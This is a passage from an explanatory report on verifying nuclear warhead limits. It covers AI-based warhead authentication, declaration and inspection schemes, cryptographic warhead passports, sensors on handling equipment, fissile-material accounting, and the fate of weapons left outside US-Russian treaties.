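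The team has not yet tested plutonium or a fake with the wrong shape. It also has not worked out how to authenticate the rest of the equipment, including the detector, power supply and cables. A bug in any of these would defeat the purpose of using a simple circuit, so the trust problem is smaller but not solved.

Researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy trained a neural network on simulated measurements to recognise genuine warheads without a template. In *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm*, Lyu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) argue that templates can leak secrets and that each one works for only one warhead design. According to The Star's *China unveils world’s first AI nuke inspector* (2025), the team has cleared only the first step and has withheld specific data because warhead designs are classified.

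The secrecy could be a serious problem, because inspectors who can't examine the simulated warheads used in training can't easily tell whether the network would also accept a particular kind of fake. A neural network is also much harder to check than 500 electrical parts, so the scheme may avoid the need for a trusted warhead but make the equipment harder to trust.

The measurements have improved a good deal since the Trilateral Initiative, and a treaty might not need to use them on every warhead. Pomper and colleagues consider all direct checks for the presence of a warhead highly intrusive and treat them as an optional addition to a system that mainly tracks warheads through records and sensors on the equipment that handles them.

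## How a declared total could be checked for hidden warheads

An inspector who can confirm that one object is a warhead still doesn't know how many warheads the country owns. To check a total, inspectors would need a list of warheads, a way to tell the listed warheads apart, a record of where each one goes, and visits to compare the list with what is in the depots. They would also need a way to look for warheads that the country left off the list, which is much harder.

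*Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control* (Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi, 2021) outlines a treaty that would set one ceiling on all Russian and American warheads, whether deployed, stored or retired. A device would count as a warhead from the moment it contained both high explosive and fissile material (plutonium or highly enriched uranium) until its owner separated the two.

Acton and colleagues would count retired warheads because Russia and the United States store them with usable ones and inspectors couldn't tell them apart. This could become a political problem. Russian warheads have shorter service lives than American ones and need regular remanufacture, so Acton and colleagues expected Russia to end up with the longer queue for dismantlement. An equal ceiling would then leave Russia with fewer usable warheads. In January 2026, though, the American queue was still longer.

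### From the declaration to the inspection

The treaty would work roughly as follows.

1. **Each country declares its warheads.** Within 90 days of the treaty taking effect, it gives the total, the sites where it keeps warheads, the number at each site, and diagrams of the buildings and rooms.
2. **It identifies the containers.** Each warhead container has its own identifier, and the country lists the containers room by room.
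3. **It reports changes.** Every ten days it reports any changes to the list, including warheads it has assembled or taken apart. Every 180 days it provides a complete new list.
4. **It reports movements.** Before a transport between sites, it names the origin, the destination, the containers and a ten-day window in which the transport will leave. It also reports when the warheads have arrived and when its crews have unloaded them.
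5. **Inspectors visit.** They arrive at short notice and name a site, where the host has to restrict movement almost immediately. They count the containers and read the identifiers in an agreed number of rooms, and look into some rooms that the host has declared empty.

The ten-day window lets the other country follow a warhead from one depot to the next without learning when the convoy will be on the road.

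Inspectors would not see any warheads, because both countries' secrecy rules forbid it. They would assume that a container declared to hold a warhead does hold one, so the container would be a proxy for the warhead, as the reentry vehicle was under New START. This assumption is usually safe, because a country gains nothing under a ceiling by declaring an empty container.

Acton and colleagues identify two exceptions. Russia has received "super containers" that hold several ordinary ones, and it could understate how many are inside, so inspectors would need the right to have some super containers opened. A country could also pretend to dismantle warheads by sending empty containers to the dismantlement plant. To detect this, inspectors would have to confirm that the warheads were real, and the researchers thought the technology for that was far from ready.

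Containers are a poor proxy compared with silos because they are small and a country could build more without anyone noticing. Counting them is therefore useful only inside the buildings that inspectors may enter, and the two countries could easily disagree about which buildings those are. Under New START, the host country drew the boundary of the inspection area, which caused little trouble because the other country would have noticed if the host left out a silo. A warhead, however, could be hidden in a garage just outside the boundary.

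Access to the depots would also be difficult to negotiate. The United States took from 1998 to 2003 to agree on access to Russian warhead storage sites for a programme to improve the sites' security. Even then, its staff could go only as far as the fence around the storage buildings.

### How many entries to check

Inspectors don't need to check the whole list. Suppose that a share f of the entries is false, for example because a room listed as empty contains a warhead. The chance that a randomly chosen entry is true is 1 − f, so the chance that n chosen entries are all true is about (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one false entry is therefore about

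1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of the entries are false, 60 checks have a 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45 per cent, chance of finding at least one. Raising that chance to 95 per cent takes about 300 checks. The table shows how quickly the number of checks needed falls as the share of false entries rises. The second column assumes a list of 4,400 entries, the size of the Russian stockpile, with one hidden warhead behind each false entry.

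| Share of entries that are false | Hidden warheads | Chance of detection with 60 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 44 | 45% | 299 |
| 2% | 88 | 70% | 149 |
| 5% | 220 | 95% | 59 |
| 10% | 440 | more than 99% | 29 |

Acton and colleagues think that a violation would have to involve hundreds of warheads to matter militarily, because each country would still have a few thousand. By that standard, about 60 random checks would be enough. A much larger arsenal, with a longer list to check, wouldn't need many more.

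Martin Hellman, a Stanford cryptographer, told Pomper and colleagues, who in 2024 published a plan for tracking warheads, that even a 10 per cent risk of being caught would probably deter a cheater. That may be too optimistic, since the United States and its NATO allies concluded that Russia had broken the INF Treaty by building and deploying the 9M729, a missile with launchers that satellites can see.

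The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every false entry they check. If they recognised only half, and 1 per cent of entries were false, 300 checks would give a 78 per cent chance of finding at least one, instead of 95 per cent.

A bigger problem is that inspectors choose a site and check many containers there, rather than choosing each entry from the whole country. Suppose Russia kept all 44 hidden warheads at one of its roughly 40 permanent storage sites, and inspectors visited five of those sites at random, checking 60 entries at each. They would check 300 entries but have only a 5 in 40 chance, or 12.5 per cent, of visiting the right site. Inspectors could improve on this by using satellite images and other intelligence to choose sites, but the number of separate sites they visit matters more than the number of containers they check.

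Random checks also can't find a warhead that isn't on the list. Suppose a country has 4,400 warheads, declares 4,000 of them accurately, and keeps the other 400 in an undeclared building. None of the entries is false, so f is zero, and the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − 0)ⁿ = 0 even if inspectors check all 4,000 entries.

### Warhead passports

A detailed list of warheads would reveal a lot about a country's forces. For example, a complete maintenance record could show how long its warheads last and how reliable they are. Perry and his co-author, Daniil Zhukov, designed a "warhead passport" to let one country check another's records without reading most of them. The passport is a chain of cryptographic commitments, which are coded records that hide data but let the other side check later that it hasn't been changed.

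1. **The two countries agree on the rules.** These include where a warhead may be, which operations may follow which, and how long a journey may take. Each country then sends a commitment to the starting record of every warhead.
2. **Something happens to a warhead.** Suppose the United States moves one. It records the time, place, warhead status, operation, staff involved and identifying numbers of some components. It also includes the code of the warhead's previous record, which links the two.
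3. **The owner turns the record into a code.** A computer combines each item in the record with a secret number and puts the result through a hash function, which produces a short code that nobody can work back from. It then combines these codes in pairs, and the results in pairs, until one code is left. This is the commitment, and the United States sends it to Russia.
4. **The owner adds a proof.** This is a zero-knowledge proof, like the one with the marbles, but done by computer. It shows that the change from the previous record to the new one follows the rules, without revealing either record.
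5. **The other country checks the proof.** If it is valid, Russia stores the code.
6. **The other country opens some records.** At agreed intervals, Russia can choose a code and ask for particular items, such as the place and the operation. The United States reveals them along with enough of the intermediate codes for Russia to recalculate the final one. If the result matches the stored code, the United States hasn't changed those items since it sent the commitment.

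Opening one record can also reveal something about others. Suppose Russia learns that a commitment records maintenance at Pantex, the American warhead plant in Texas, and is also given the link to the previous record. It then knows which earlier code belongs to the same warhead. If the rules allow maintenance only on an inactive warhead already at the plant, Russia also knows that the warhead was inactive and at Pantex at the time of the earlier record.

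The system allows for accidents. If a blizzard delays a Russian warhead train beyond the permitted time, Russia can't produce the normal proof. Instead, it marks the record as an exception and reveals its explanation, which the United States can accept or refer to a joint commission.

Neither country would trust a hash function chosen by the other, so the system uses an American and a Russian one together. Anyone substituting a false record would have to defeat both. The proofs also depend on shared parameters, which the two countries would have to create jointly at the start, because with this type of proof anyone who knows the secret values behind the parameters can forge proofs.

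Perry and Zhukov built a prototype and tested it on 151 made-up cases. Preparing and producing a proof took about 37 minutes on a rented cloud computer, and checking one took less than 25 milliseconds. They estimate that a treaty with 10,000 events a day would need 22.3 gigabytes of storage over 30 years. Producing that many proofs would require about 260 such computers running continuously, a modest cost for a nuclear-armed country. The rules in the tests were based on unclassified documents and interviews with retired American officials, so a real treaty might need more complicated ones.

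The cryptography therefore seems workable, but it proves only that the owner hasn't rewritten a record after sending its commitment and that each recorded change follows the rules. It doesn't prove that a recorded warhead exists, that a recorded event happened, or that every warhead has a passport. A country that left out 400 warheads would send no commitments for them, so the proofs wouldn't reveal the omission. By default the codes hide even how many warheads they cover, and the other country can work out the number only gradually, by opening records.

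Perry and Zhukov argue that the records would be accurate because each country would take them from the database it already uses to manage its warheads, DIAMONDS in the United States and AICMS in Russia. Keeping a second, false database would increase the risk of losing track of a weapon, and foreign intelligence might notice that it didn't match activity at the depots.

This is a good reason to expect honest records for the warheads a country declares, but a weaker reason to expect it to declare every warhead. A country could keep one accurate database of 4,400 warheads for its own use and send commitments for only 4,000 of them, without its staff losing track of any weapon.

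Passports would make it riskier for a country to leave warheads out of its declaration. If somebody found one of them, the country would have to open a passport with a record that matched the time and place, and it couldn't create one afterwards because the other country would already have the earlier codes. A single warhead without a passport would prove a violation, so inspectors wouldn't have to count the rest. However, passports don't help anyone find an undeclared warhead.

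### Sensors on trucks, railcars and gates

In a 2024 plan, Pomper and colleagues at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies try to connect the passports to physical evidence. The plan relies on warheads seldom moving without special equipment. Both countries use dedicated trucks, railcars, cranes and forklifts, which they certify for nuclear work and keep at secure sites. Pomper's team calls this a "closed system". Attaching sensors to warheads would break safety and security rules, so the two countries would attach them to the equipment and the depot gates.

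For example, if Russia moved a warhead from a truck to a train, it would add a record to the warhead's passport. Sensors in the truck would have logged its route and when its doors opened, and sensors on the forklift and the railcar would have logged the transfer. These logs should all agree with the passport. To hide the movement, a country would have to falsify or omit entries in both the passport and the logs consistently.

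The sensors would not transmit anything, because live data would show an enemy where to attack. At least 30 days later, inspectors would read the sensors or the host would send the data in coded form. The researchers found a commercial vehicle tracker for about $50 and estimate that trackers for 2,000 trucks would cost about $100,000, plus modifications. The modifications would probably cost far more, since someone would have to develop a tamper-proof version with its own power supply.

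Confirming the first declaration would be more difficult. Under the plan, both countries would stop all movements of warheads and their equipment while inspectors visited the sites and installed sensors. At least six four-person teams would take turns, half of them working at any time, and each team could cover about two sites a week. At that rate, the 55 Russian sites in the researchers' earlier demonstration would take about nine weeks. Neither country has ever agreed to anything like this, and both would have to postpone routine maintenance that involved moving warheads.

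The plan covers two ways a country might cheat. In one, it keeps a "shadow stockpile" entirely outside the closed system. Pomper and colleagues argue that such a stockpile would need its own trucks, cranes, guards and storage buildings, which satellite images would probably reveal over time. If each secret transfer had a 5 per cent chance of detection, for example, a country that made 14 transfers would have about a 51 per cent chance of being caught (1 − 0.95¹⁴).

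The 5 per cent figure is hypothetical, and the calculation treats each transfer as a separate risk. A country that had found a route that satellites didn't watch could use it repeatedly at little extra risk. It could also move the warheads before the treaty took effect and then leave them alone, but not indefinitely, because warheads contain parts with limited lives, such as tritium (a radioactive form of hydrogen that decays). Hiding warheads for decades would therefore be harder than hiding them for a few years, and probably harder for Russia than for the United States because Russian warheads need replacing sooner.

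In the other scenario, an undeclared warhead travels with a declared one. The researchers call this the best way to hide a warhead inside the system, because the truck, gate and passport records would all match the declared warhead's journey. To catch it, sensors would have to count the warheads in a truck by their radiation. The plan lists such sensors but rates them as much more intrusive, since the host may worry that they would collect design information. The cheapest version of the system is therefore weakest against this scheme.

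### Looking for warheads outside the list

The two groups disagree about how to search for undeclared sites. Acton and colleagues think satellites and other national technical means would probably be enough, because the equipment and activity needed to keep hundreds of warheads safe and usable would attract attention at a place that wasn't supposed to have any. They would leave out "challenge" inspections of undeclared sites, which would be highly intrusive and hard to negotiate.

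Pomper and colleagues want a yearly quota of inspections at suspect sites. Inspectors could visit places that look like warhead depots, or that have containers large enough to hold a warhead and the right kinds of vehicles. They could also use ground-penetrating radar to look for tunnels.

The evidence from Belarus favours the second approach. After three years of satellite images of the Asipovichy depot, outsiders still couldn't tell whether it held any warheads, which an inspection could have settled in a day. Acton and colleagues themselves recommend that each government study how much confidence its satellites can provide. They may still be right that insisting on these inspections would prevent any agreement. If a hidden reserve would have to be large to matter, a treaty that relied on satellites would be better than none.

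### Showing that a site is empty

Acton and colleagues also propose a smaller agreement that would let inspectors practise this kind of visit. Russia and NATO would each suggest storage sites in the other's territory that it suspected of holding warheads. The two sides would then agree on two to five pairs of sites, one on each side, and inspectors would confirm that they held no nuclear warheads.

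The absence of warheads is easier to verify than their presence because an honest host has no warhead design to protect there. A detector that picks up only natural background radiation reveals nothing about warhead design, so inspectors need neither a trusted warhead nor an information barrier. They could open any warhead container, since it should be empty.

Each inspection would last up to 12 hours. Inspectors could look inside any room with an entrance large enough for a test cylinder one metre long and half a metre wide, which represents the smallest plausible warhead container. The host could cover sensitive objects, and inspectors could use radiation detectors to check the covered objects and any conventional-weapon containers. They could also search up to two vehicles of their choice. The host could try to shield a warhead under a cover, but the researchers suggest that inspectors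 could respond by measuring for longer.

The main weakness is that the inspection could take place up to 60 days after the two sides chose the site, which gives the host plenty of time to move warheads elsewhere. The inspecting country would watch the site by satellite, and the researchers consider the risk acceptable for a voluntary measure. For a treaty, they propose that inspectors name the site only after arriving in the country. The host could also refuse any site, and a refusal might mean either that warheads were there or that the site was sensitive for another reason.

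A few inspections could still be valuable. NATO has long worried that Russia keeps warheads at a depot in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. In a war, NATO might attack the depot to prevent a nuclear strike, and Russia might mistake this for the start of a larger attack. If inspectors had confirmed that the depot was empty, NATO would have less reason to attack it, though Russia could bring warheads in later.

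The same method could support a rule that non-strategic warheads may be kept only at declared sites. Inspectors at any other base wouldn't have to count or identify anything, since even one warhead there would be a violation. The rule would limit where the weapons are, and so how quickly crews could use them, but not how many a country could have.

### Counting plutonium and uranium instead

Another way to look for hidden warheads is to start with the material in them. The plutonium and enriched uranium come from large industrial plants. Inspectors could estimate how much a country had ever produced, subtract what it had used up or could show them, and ask whether the remainder was enough for a secret reserve:

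possible hidden warheads = (material produced − material used up − material accounted for) ÷ material per warhead

For plutonium, the estimate would start with the operating history of the country's reactors, because how much plutonium a reactor makes depends mainly on how much energy it has produced. For uranium, it would start with how much uranium the enrichment plants processed and to what level they enriched it. Inspectors could compare the records with each other and with physical traces in the old plants. Unlike random checks of a list, this method also accounts for warheads that the owner never declared.

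A small error in the estimate of past plutonium production could hide many warheads. If each of the roughly 5,000 American warheads and 20,000 separate cores contained 4 kilograms of plutonium, as in the 1990 model weapon, they would contain about 100 tonnes in all. A 1 per cent error in the estimate would be one tonne, enough for 250 warheads, and a 5 per cent error would be enough for 1,250. If inspectors estimated production at 100 tonnes and could find only 99, they couldn't tell whether the old records were wrong or the missing tonne was in hidden warheads.

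The amount in each warhead is also secret. The missing tonne would be enough for about 330 warheads at 3 kilograms each, or about 170 at 6 kilograms. The method could therefore rule out a hidden reserve of several thousand warheads but probably not one of a few hundred.

Material is also a poor guide to how many warheads a country has now. The American cores and warheads together would suggest a possible arsenal of about 25,000, nearly seven times the actual stockpile. A count of material, like a count of launchers, gives only an upper bound.

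Accounting for weapons material gives a tighter limit on warhead numbers when a country has little material to spare. Acton and colleagues suggest that China and the United States both promise to stop producing material for weapons and exchange confidential figures for their stocks. According to the report, the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged that China's existing stock was too small for it to match the United States in warheads, so ending production would cap the Chinese arsenal without inspectors visiting missile bases or counting warheads. China would reveal only the approximate maximum size of its arsenal, not where its weapons were.

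Even so, the researchers consider it practically impossible to verify the stock figures fully, and checking that enrichment plants had stopped making weapons material could require visits. If China wanted to keep producing plutonium for civilian reactors, it would have to put the new material under international monitoring. But inspectors would be watching a few large plants, which are much easier to find than warheads.

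## What happened to the weapons left outside the limits

The United States and Russia never set up a system for checking each other's warhead totals, yet both got rid of most of the weapons that no treaty limited. Many of these cuts began with promises that neither country could check.

### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives

In 1991 the Soviet Union was breaking up, and President George H. W. Bush worried that the Kremlin might lose control of its nuclear weapons. On 27 September he promised to bring home and destroy all American ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, such as artillery shells. He also promised to stop carrying tactical nuclear weapons on surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft in normal circumstances, which left the United States free to put them back in a crisis. Mikhail Gorbachev made similar promises eight days later, whereas START I had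 taken nine years to negotiate. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, extended Gorbachev's promises in January 1992.

These pledges, known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, were politically but not legally binding, and nobody could verify them. Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* calls them "reciprocal unilateral commitments". With no agreed text, researchers still disagree about what the pledges included. Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* (2018) lists a cut of about two-thirds in American gravity bombs, while the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* (2017) says the initiatives did not cover the gravity bombs in Europe.

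The United States finished withdrawing its weapons in 1992 and destroying them in 2003, according to the Arms Control Association. It destroyed about 2,000 artillery shells and short-range missiles and all its nuclear depth bombs. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine promised in December 1991 to return the Soviet tactical weapons on their territory to Russia by July 1992, and all three did.

Both countries also had their own reasons to make these cuts. Woolf points out that the United States saved money by cancelling programmes to modernise its short-range weapons, while Russia was worried about the security of warheads stored far from Moscow. A government that wants to get rid of a weapon has little reason to cheat, so the lack of inspections mattered less than it would have for weapons either side wanted to keep.

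Russia has published little about what it did with the rest. The table compares its pledges with a 2007 statement by Colonel-General Vladimir Verkhovtsev and with concerns the US State Department raised in June 2005.

| Weapons | Soviet and Russian pledges | Verkhovtsev's account in 2007 | Questioned by Washington in 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground forces: artillery shells, mines and tactical missile warheads | Eliminate all | Russia had committed itself to removing them completely | Yes, for artillery shells and mines |
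| Air-defence warheads | Put in central storage; eliminate half | Cut by 60 per cent in the "missile defense troops" | Yes |
| Ships and submarines | Put in central storage; eliminate a third | Cut by 30 per cent on nuclear submarines | No |
| Air force | Eliminate half; store the rest if the United States did likewise | Cut by 50 per cent | No |
| Land-based naval aircraft | Put in central storage | No figure | Yes |

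The State Department complained that Russia had "failed to state publicly" whether it had eliminated these weapons, but it did not accuse Russia of keeping particular warheads. In an earlier exchange, according to Arms Control Today, the department had said that Russia was "for the most part" carrying out its pledges. The department's 2017 compliance report left out the concerns of 2005. The U.S. State Department (2020) gave the initiatives their own section in its compliance report, but its *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) goes straight from New START to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

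Russia's defence ministry claimed to have met its obligations by "dismantling nuclear warheads from ground-based tactical missiles". This could mean that Russia destroyed the warheads, as Gorbachev had promised, or only that it removed them from the missiles.

Gorbachev's pledge on ground forces is the easiest to judge because he promised to eliminate all their warheads. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the Russian army has 232 today. If that is even roughly right, Russia either kept some of the old warheads or later replaced them. But this is an outside estimate, and Russia has never opened a depot to let anyone check it.

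The other elimination pledges are harder to judge because they covered fractions of arsenals whose size Russia never declared. An inspector who counted every remaining air-defence warhead still couldn't tell whether Russia had destroyed half of those it had in 1991 without knowing the original number.

The pledges were also easy to reverse. In 2005 Russia told a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty that all its tactical weapons were in central storage on its own territory. When Putin announced in 2023 that he would station some in Belarus, he didn't have to withdraw from any treaty.

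### Declarations for sea-launched cruise missiles

START I dealt with nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles by declaration. Soviet negotiators wanted to limit them, and the United States did not want them in the treaty. These missiles have a much shorter range than intercontinental missiles, but a submarine near the American coast could use one to hit Washington. SIPRI cites them as a reason it is hard to define tactical weapons by range or mission.

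The United States objected partly because the missiles were hard to count. The US Navy planned to buy about 4,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles, 758 of them nuclear. The nuclear and conventional versions looked alike, and a treaty that counted every Tomahawk as nuclear would have overstated the number of nuclear ones about fivefold. Soviet inspectors would have needed access to American warships and submarines to tell the two versions apart, and the navy refused even to confirm or deny which ships carried nuclear weapons.

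At their summit in December 1987, Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to handle these missiles outside START's limits on warheads and delivery vehicles. When the two countries signed START I in July 1991, they added separate declarations that were politically binding:

- Each year, each country would state the largest number of nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres that it planned to deploy in each of the next five years.
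- None of these numbers could exceed 880.
- The two countries would confidentially exchange figures for missiles with ranges of 300 to 600 kilometres.

The ceiling was higher than the 758 missiles the US Navy had planned, so it didn't force the United States to cut anything. But a country at the ceiling could have had almost 15 per cent more warheads than the 6,000 the treaty allowed under its counting rules.

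The declarations had some value without inspections. Each country would get up to five years' notice if the other planned to expand, and its intelligence agencies would have a specific number to compare with what they saw. But a false declaration would have been hard to expose. Even the Soviet helicopters in the Black Sea experiment, which came within 30 metres of the ship, could locate a missile only roughly.

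Nobody found out how well the arrangement would have worked, because within ten weeks of signing START I, both presidents promised to take these missiles off their ships. When the treaty entered into force in December 1994, neither country was supposed to have any at sea. The declarations ended with START I in 2009, and New START did not replace them. The Obama administration announced in 2010 that it would retire the American missiles. Russia still has nuclear warheads for its navy but no longer has to declare any of them.

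### How far the uncounted arsenals fell

Pomper and colleagues estimated the size of the American and Russian tactical arsenals from 1991 to 2021. The table shows the lower of their two estimates for Russia, and the higher one starts at 21,700 warheads.

| Year | Russian tactical warheads, lower estimate | Change over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 15,000 | – |
| 1996 | 7,500 | −50% |
| 2001 | 4,000 | −47% |
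| 2006 | 2,330 | −42% |
| 2011 | 2,080 | −11% |
| 2016 | 1,950 | −6% |
| 2021 | 1,912 | −2% |

This is a fall of 87 per cent in 30 years, nearly all of it in the first 15. Strategic weapons, which the treaties did limit, fell by almost the same proportion. Woolf puts each country's deployed strategic warheads at more than 10,000 before the treaties of 1987 to 2010 and at fewer than 1,550 under New START, a cut of about 85 per cent.

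In 1991 the United States had nearly 5,000 tactical weapons deployed overseas, and it now has about 100 there. Its whole stockpile, including stored warheads, fell almost by half before the first treaty to limit strategic warheads was legally in force, from 21,392 in 1990 to 10,979 at the end of 1994, when START I took effect.

These estimates probably reflect both real cuts and changes in researchers' opinions. For example, the Russian figure stayed at 3,400 from 2003 to 2005 and then fell by more than 1,000 in one year. Russia may have retired that many warheads at once, or researchers may have revised their figure, and the series doesn't show which. The overall decline is much too large for revisions alone to explain.

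Growth has since resumed in several countries. According to The Washington Times (2026), SIPRI found that American and Russian stockpiles stayed fairly stable in 2025, but it expects both countries' modernisation programmes to enlarge them. It thinks Russia's stockpile would grow mainly by putting more warheads on strategic missiles. The United States could do the same, reactivate empty launchers and add new tactical weapons. Britain is expanding its stockpile and plans to buy 12 F-35A aircraft that can carry American nuclear bombs.

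China is expanding its nuclear arsenal faster than any other country. It is filling its three northern silo fields and working on 30 more silos in its eastern mountains. None of the seven treaties limited Chinese weapons, but other countries can count silos by satellite, so China's growth is poor evidence that countries expand whatever others can't see.

A category of weapons does not necessarily grow when a treaty leaves it out. Russia's tactical arsenal, which no treaty limited, shrank in the 1990s along with its strategic arsenal, which was under treaty limits. The same events probably drove both declines. The Cold War had ended, Russia had little money, and many of the weapons were old or no longer had targets.

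The history of the treaties supports this explanation. Woolf argues that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted limits only after they had already decided they needed fewer weapons. In 2001 President George W. Bush intended to cut American strategic forces without a treaty, and the Congressional Research Service records that he put the cuts into the Moscow Treaty only because Russia insisted. If governments decided on the cuts before they wrote the limits, it is less surprising that weapons without limits also declined.

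START I may still have indirectly made it easier to give up tactical weapons, because it gave each government a clearer view of the other's most dangerous weapons. Russia stopped cutting its tactical weapons earlier than the United States did. By 2006 it had reached roughly the number it still has, and no agreement obliged it to go lower.

### Estimates made without inspections

The US government estimates that Russia has 1,000 to 2,000 tactical warheads, but it does not publish the method behind the estimate. The State Department repeated the figure in 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Independent researchers explain more of their reasoning, which shows why the range is so wide.

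One way to estimate how many tactical warheads Russia has left is to start with the Soviet arsenal and subtract the cuts. Estimates of that arsenal in 1991 ranged from 12,000 to 21,700 warheads. If Russia has cut 90 per cent since then, it has between 1,200 and 2,170 left. The high figure is still 1.8 times the low one, because a percentage cut reduces both in the same proportion, so better information about the cuts can't remove the uncertainty about the 1991 total.

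Another method starts with launchers. Suppose that an analyst thinks Russia has 300 suitable aircraft, that half of them have a nuclear role, and that each of those has three warheads:

300 × 0.5 × 3 = 450 warheads

If each of the three numbers could be 20 per cent too high or too low, the answer could be anywhere from about 230 to 780. Some errors cancel when an analyst adds up several types of weapon, but not if the analyst has overestimated the nuclear role of every type.

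Estimates for Congress of Russia's nonstrategic warheads have fallen since 2006, when *Nonstrategic Nuclear Weapons* (Woolf, 2006) gave a range of 3,000 to 8,000. The range was 2,000 to 6,000 in the 2011 edition (Woolf, 2011) and 1,000 to 6,000 in the 2015 edition (Woolf, 2015). The Congressional Research Service (2020) still used 1,000 to 6,000, but a later edition of its *Nonstrategic Nuclear Weapons* narrowed the range to 1,000 to 2,000.

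| Edition | Range for Russia | Highest ÷ lowest | Figure for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 3,000–8,000 | 2.7 | about 1,100 |
| 2015 | 1,000–6,000 | 6 | about 760 |
| 2020 | 1,000–6,000 | 6 | about 500 |
| Later edition | 1,000–2,000 | 2 | about 230 |

Different definitions may explain some of the gap. In *New Report* (2012), Kristensen estimated that the two countries together had about 2,800 warheads assigned to tactical forces, and several thousand more that were retired and awaiting dismantlement. An estimate that included the retired warheads would have been much higher, even if its author agreed with Kristensen about what each depot held.

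Independent estimates can also change suddenly. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* (2026) cites the Federation of American Scientists' figure of 1,477. Kristensen and colleagues' latest estimate is 317 higher, a difference larger than the American tactical arsenal.

The US government can be more precise about strategic weapons. Earlier data from New START gave analysts a starting point even after inspections stopped. The State Department judged that Russia was "probably close" to the treaty's limit for much of 2025 and "likely exceeded" it towards the end of the year. It also had high confidence that Russia did not go far above the limit.

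The estimated range for Russia's tactical warheads is too wide for the United States to detect moderate changes. Russia could add 500 warheads to a stockpile of 1,200, or halve a stockpile of 2,000, and stay within the range, so Washington might not notice either change. The State Department's 2026 finding of no large increase doesn't rule out a smaller one.

The United States has about 200 tactical weapons, so across the range of estimates for Russia, the Russian advantage could be anywhere from five to one to ten to one. Admiral Correll cited only the top of the range, "up to 2,000." A cautious planner has reason to use the higher number, and so does an official who wants money for new weapons. If Russian planners do the same with American forces, each side will prepare for a larger arsenal than the other has.

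For many military purposes, though, the exact number matters little. A war in which Russia used even 100 tactical weapons would be a catastrophe, and 1,000 would be enough for nearly any plan. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonstrategic Nuclear Weapons* (2019), the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review concluded that the United States did not need tactical forces that "quantitatively match or mimic" Russia's. Uncertainty about the number therefore does more harm to arms control, which needs a starting number, than to deterrence.

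### Whether limits pushed investment into exempt weapons

A treaty might move some investment into an exempt category, even if that category doesn't have to grow. The history of the Tomahawk gives some support for this. SALT I, which the United States signed in May 1972, limited ballistic missile launchers but not cruise missiles. Soon after the signing, Defence Secretary Melvin Laird asked Congress for money to start work on a strategic sea-launched cruise missile. That programme produced the Tomahawk, which START I's negotiators had to work around nineteen years later.

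The clearest example of growth under SALT I is the rise in warheads per missile, which the agreement also did not limit. The United States deployed its first long-range missile with independently targeted warheads in 1970, two years before the agreement, so SALT I can't have started the trend but may have strengthened it. Once launchers were limited, a country that wanted more warheads on missiles had to put more on each one.

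Russia's newer weapons, which Evans saw as exploiting New START's definitions, are a harder case. In March 2018 Putin announced six new systems, several of which the treaty did not limit. Rose Gottemoeller, in her introduction to the 2022 study by Pomper and colleagues, goes through the list:

| System | What it is | Under New START's limits? |
|---|---|---|
| Sarmat | Heavy intercontinental missile | Yes |
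| Avangard | Hypersonic glider launched from intercontinental missiles | Yes |
| Kinzhal | Air-launched ballistic missile | No |
| Burevestnik | Nuclear-powered cruise missile | No |
| Poseidon | Nuclear-powered underwater drone | No |
| Peresvet | Mobile laser that dazzles sensors | Not a nuclear weapon |

Two of the five nuclear systems counted under New START, so avoiding the treaty's limits can't explain the whole programme. American missile defence explains more of it. Russian officials have long worried that American defences and long-range conventional weapons could weaken their nuclear forces. A glider that manoeuvres, a cruise missile with almost unlimited range and an underwater drone are ways to get past missile defences, and Russia would have wanted them with or without the treaty. New START may have made the three exempt systems more attractive, since Russia could add them without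 giving up any of its 1,550 warheads.

The weapons left outside the limits have added little to Russia's strategic forces so far. Russia tested Burevestnik and Poseidon in 2025, but US intelligence agencies reported in 2026 that Russia's new systems had failed several tests. A country that mainly wanted more warheads could have put them on existing missiles much more cheaply, though this would have broken New START. Now that the treaty has expired, SIPRI expects most of the growth in Russia's strategic forces to come from adding warheads to existing missiles, which suggests that the treaty did hold down the number of warheads on them.

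American interest in new tactical weapons has a different cause. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review recommended a new nuclear sea-launched cruise missile to deter regional aggression. This was a response to Russia's tactical arsenal, which New START had left unlimited. The gap in the treaty did contribute to American investment, because it left Russia with a large advantage, but the United States wasn't trying to get around a limit on its own forces.

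Events since New START expired also suggest that evasion of treaty limits does not explain the interest in tactical weapons. In August 2026 the Arms Control Association reported that the Pentagon was planning new guidance that would give tactical weapons a larger role and might reduce some missions for strategic ones. No treaty now limits either kind, so the Pentagon has no legal reason to prefer tactical weapons. Officials said they wanted to give the president more options for limited nuclear use.

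## Whether verification was the real obstacle

The usual explanation for why no treaty limited the total number of warheads has three premises:

- The United States and Russia both wanted a total limit.
- They had no reliable way to verify one.
- Neither would accept a limit that it couldn't verify.

If all three premises are true, better instruments or wider access to depots could have led to a treaty. If one government didn't want the limit, or both were willing to do without verification, something other than verification must have prevented a treaty. Negotiators have returned to stored and tactical warheads several times since 1994, and the reasons each attempt failed help test the premises.

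### The transparency talks of 1994 and 1995

In January 1994 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to make the reduction of nuclear weapons transparent and irreversible. Bukharin and Luongo (1999), in *U.S.-Russian Warhead Dismantlement Transparency*, list the five subjects that a joint working group then took up:

- an exchange of figures on stocks of warheads, plutonium and enriched uranium
- spot checks of the figures on plutonium and uranium
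- inspections of the plutonium and uranium from dismantled warheads
- tags and seals for following containers of warheads or their materials
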